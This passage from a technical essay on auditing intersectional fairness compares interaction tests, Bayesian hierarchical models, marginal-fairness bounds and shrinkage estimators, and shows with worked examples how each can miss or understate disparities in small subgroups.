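| Being both white and aged 40 to 60 | 0.002 |
| Number of diagnoses | Below 0.001 |

The test detected the real interaction, but it also gave a false positive when only the number of diagnoses mattered. The real interaction was easy to detect because it lowered the rate from 0.32 to 0.05 for roughly a fifth of the patients.

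Small samples can be enough to detect an interaction that affects every group. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* gives a less extreme version of the gerrymandered classifier. Put in terms of race and sex, it accepts 75% of Black men and white women and 25% of Black women and white men. With 10 people in each of the four groups, a test would detect the interaction about 95% of the time.

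An interaction confined to one small group is much harder to detect. Suppose only Black women depart from the additive pattern, with a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the sample contains 10 of them. The test would then detect the interaction less than half the time, however large the other groups are, because those groups provide no information about it. Testing the group on its own is no easier. If a classifier rejects half the population, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* flags a group of ten only when at least nine of its members are rejected. A group with a true rejection rate of 75% would meet that threshold 24% of the time.

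The tests also depend on which interactions the auditor includes. Herlihy and colleagues leave out the indicators for full combinations, because these would fit the group rates perfectly and leave no error to measure. With three attributes, the tests can therefore cover the interaction of every pair but not of all three. A classifier that accepts only people with either none or exactly two of three traits would pass every test.

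### Bayesian estimates of subgroup rates

Bayesian models can also borrow strength across subgroups, and they give a range of likely rates for each one. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, compared several such models. Logistic regression and naive Bayes had no interaction terms. The hierarchical model they recommend allows each group g to depart from the additive prediction:

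$$\mathrm{logit}(r_g) \sim \mathrm{Normal}\big(c + \beta\cdot s_g,\ \tau^2\big).$$

Here s_g lists the group's attributes, and the model estimates τ, the typical size of the departures, from the data. Modeling the rates on the logit scale keeps each one between 0 and 1.

In 2018, Foulds and colleagues tested how close each method came to the full-data result using only 1% of the data. They did this for two metrics, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates and the largest size-weighted gap. The table shows the average errors.

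| Method | Log ratio, Adult | Log ratio, COMPAS | Weighted gap, Adult | Weighted gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 2.105 | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.393 | 0.011 | 0.015 |

Both models clearly beat the measured rates. But the full-data result was a median over all the methods, some of which can't represent interactions. In a separate test with known true values, the invented risk scores were based on the sum of a person's attribute codes, which also suits methods that pool across attributes.

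On the gerrymandered classifier, the models with no interaction term, logistic regression and naive Bayes, predict 50% for all four groups. Their estimated max gap is therefore zero instead of 0.5, and more data will not change it. The regression auditor of Kearns and colleagues fails in the same way. The hierarchical model, structured regression and SureMap have a separate term for every combination of attributes, so they can recover the true rates with enough data.

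Even so, structured regression can erase an interaction in a small group. If no shared coefficient helps to explain a group's departure from the pattern, the lasso shrinks that departure by λσ²/(2n), where n is the group's size. If λ is set so that the reduction is 0.01 for a group of 1,000, it is 0.10 for a group of 100, and a measured departure of 0.25 disappears in a group of 40 or fewer.

### Bounds from single attributes

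*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* tries to avoid estimating small groups. It measures the disparity between two groups as the log of the ratio of their rates. If the attributes are independent both in the population and among people who receive a given decision, the largest log ratio between intersections for that decision is the sum of the largest log ratios for the single attributes. In the earlier example with three attributes, each attribute's ratio is 1.5, and the ratio between the extreme intersections is 0.864/0.256 = 3.375 = 1.5³.

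The 2022 paper concedes that real data almost never meet these conditions. For other cases, it bounds a weaker quantity: pick a decision at random, pick two people who received it, and compare how often their groups receive that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log ratio is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}} + \max_y \sum_k u_k(y),$$

where u_k(y) is the largest log ratio for attribute k and decision y, and s\* measures how much the dependence between attributes varies. An auditor can estimate s\* from the whole sample, so the error does not depend on the size of each subgroup.

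For the softer gerrymandered classifier, the single-attribute terms are zero and s\* is about 0.48. With δ = 0.1, the bound allows a ratio of about 70, and a second bound in the paper allows about 15. The true ratio is 3, so both bounds hold but are too loose to be useful.

The bound is zero for the original gerrymandered classifier. Everyone accepted belongs to a group with a 100% acceptance rate, and everyone rejected belongs to a group with a 100% rejection rate. Comparing two people who received the same decision therefore never reveals a disparity. The paper states that s\* is zero only when the attributes are independent, but this is true only if every group sometimes receives each decision.

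The measure can also miss nearly total exclusion. If the classifier accepts 99% of the favoured groups and 1% of the others, only about 2% of the random pairs show a difference, so at δ = 0.1 the classifier counts as perfectly fair. Himmelreich and colleagues object that the measure tolerates severe discrimination against a small share of people, but in this example the people excluded are half the population.

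The paper also proposes an approximation that drops the s\* term and merges attributes when there is enough data. Merging race and sex gives the correct ratio of 3 for the softer classifier. But the algorithm merges attributes only if every combination of their values appears with every decision, so it can never merge race and sex for the original classifier. In the 2022 experiments on census data with eight attributes, the approximation was reasonably close on average. On randomly generated data with ten attributes, the version without merging was close to zero despite real disparities.

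### The largest gap after shrinkage

The largest measured gap tends to be too high, but replacing the measured rates with shrunken ones can make it too low. Suppose a classifier selects 10% of one group and 50% of each of 99 other groups of the same size. The true max gap is about 0.40. The table applies the shrinkage formula from the start of this section, with k set to about 157, the best value for these groups.

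| People sampled per group | Weight on the group's own rate | Typical gap after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

With 50 people per group, shrinkage removes three quarters of the gap from the estimate, although the measured rates would show the gap clearly. But it also reduces the mean squared error over all 100 groups by about three quarters, because it improves the estimates for the other 99. Herlihy et al. and Khodak et al. judge their methods by average error over groups, so their results don't show that shrinkage improves the estimate of the largest gap.

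Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) give a larger example in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, using a simulated blood sugar measure for 33,000 people in 384 groups. The measured group means ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, and the shrunken ones from 34.2 to 48.1. The largest gap from the overall mean of 40.2 therefore fell from 16.7 to 7.9. Part of that fall came from shrinkage rightly removing noise. But as *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* points out, estimates for groups with too few observations tend towards the overall mean and reveal little about those groups.

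Even a correct Bayesian model has this problem if the auditor takes the maximum of its average estimates. For a known reference rate r₀, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\max_g \big|\mathbb{E}[r_g \mid \text{data}] - r_0\big| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_g |r_g - r_0| \;\Big|\; \text{data}\Big].$$

The auditor can avoid this by drawing many plausible sets of rates from the model, calculating the max gap in each, and reporting the range. This works only if the model's assumptions are sound. Foulds and colleagues found that the median of each of their two metrics over such draws was sometimes far from the true value, and often less accurate than the same metric calculated from average rates.

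Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases estimates towards less disparity, which can make a model look fairer than it is, so they urge auditors to examine confidence intervals as well. Reporting the measured rates alongside the shrunken ones would also help. In the example with 50 people per group, a reader would see the measured gap of 0.40 next to the shrunken estimate of 0.10 and would know to collect more data on that group.
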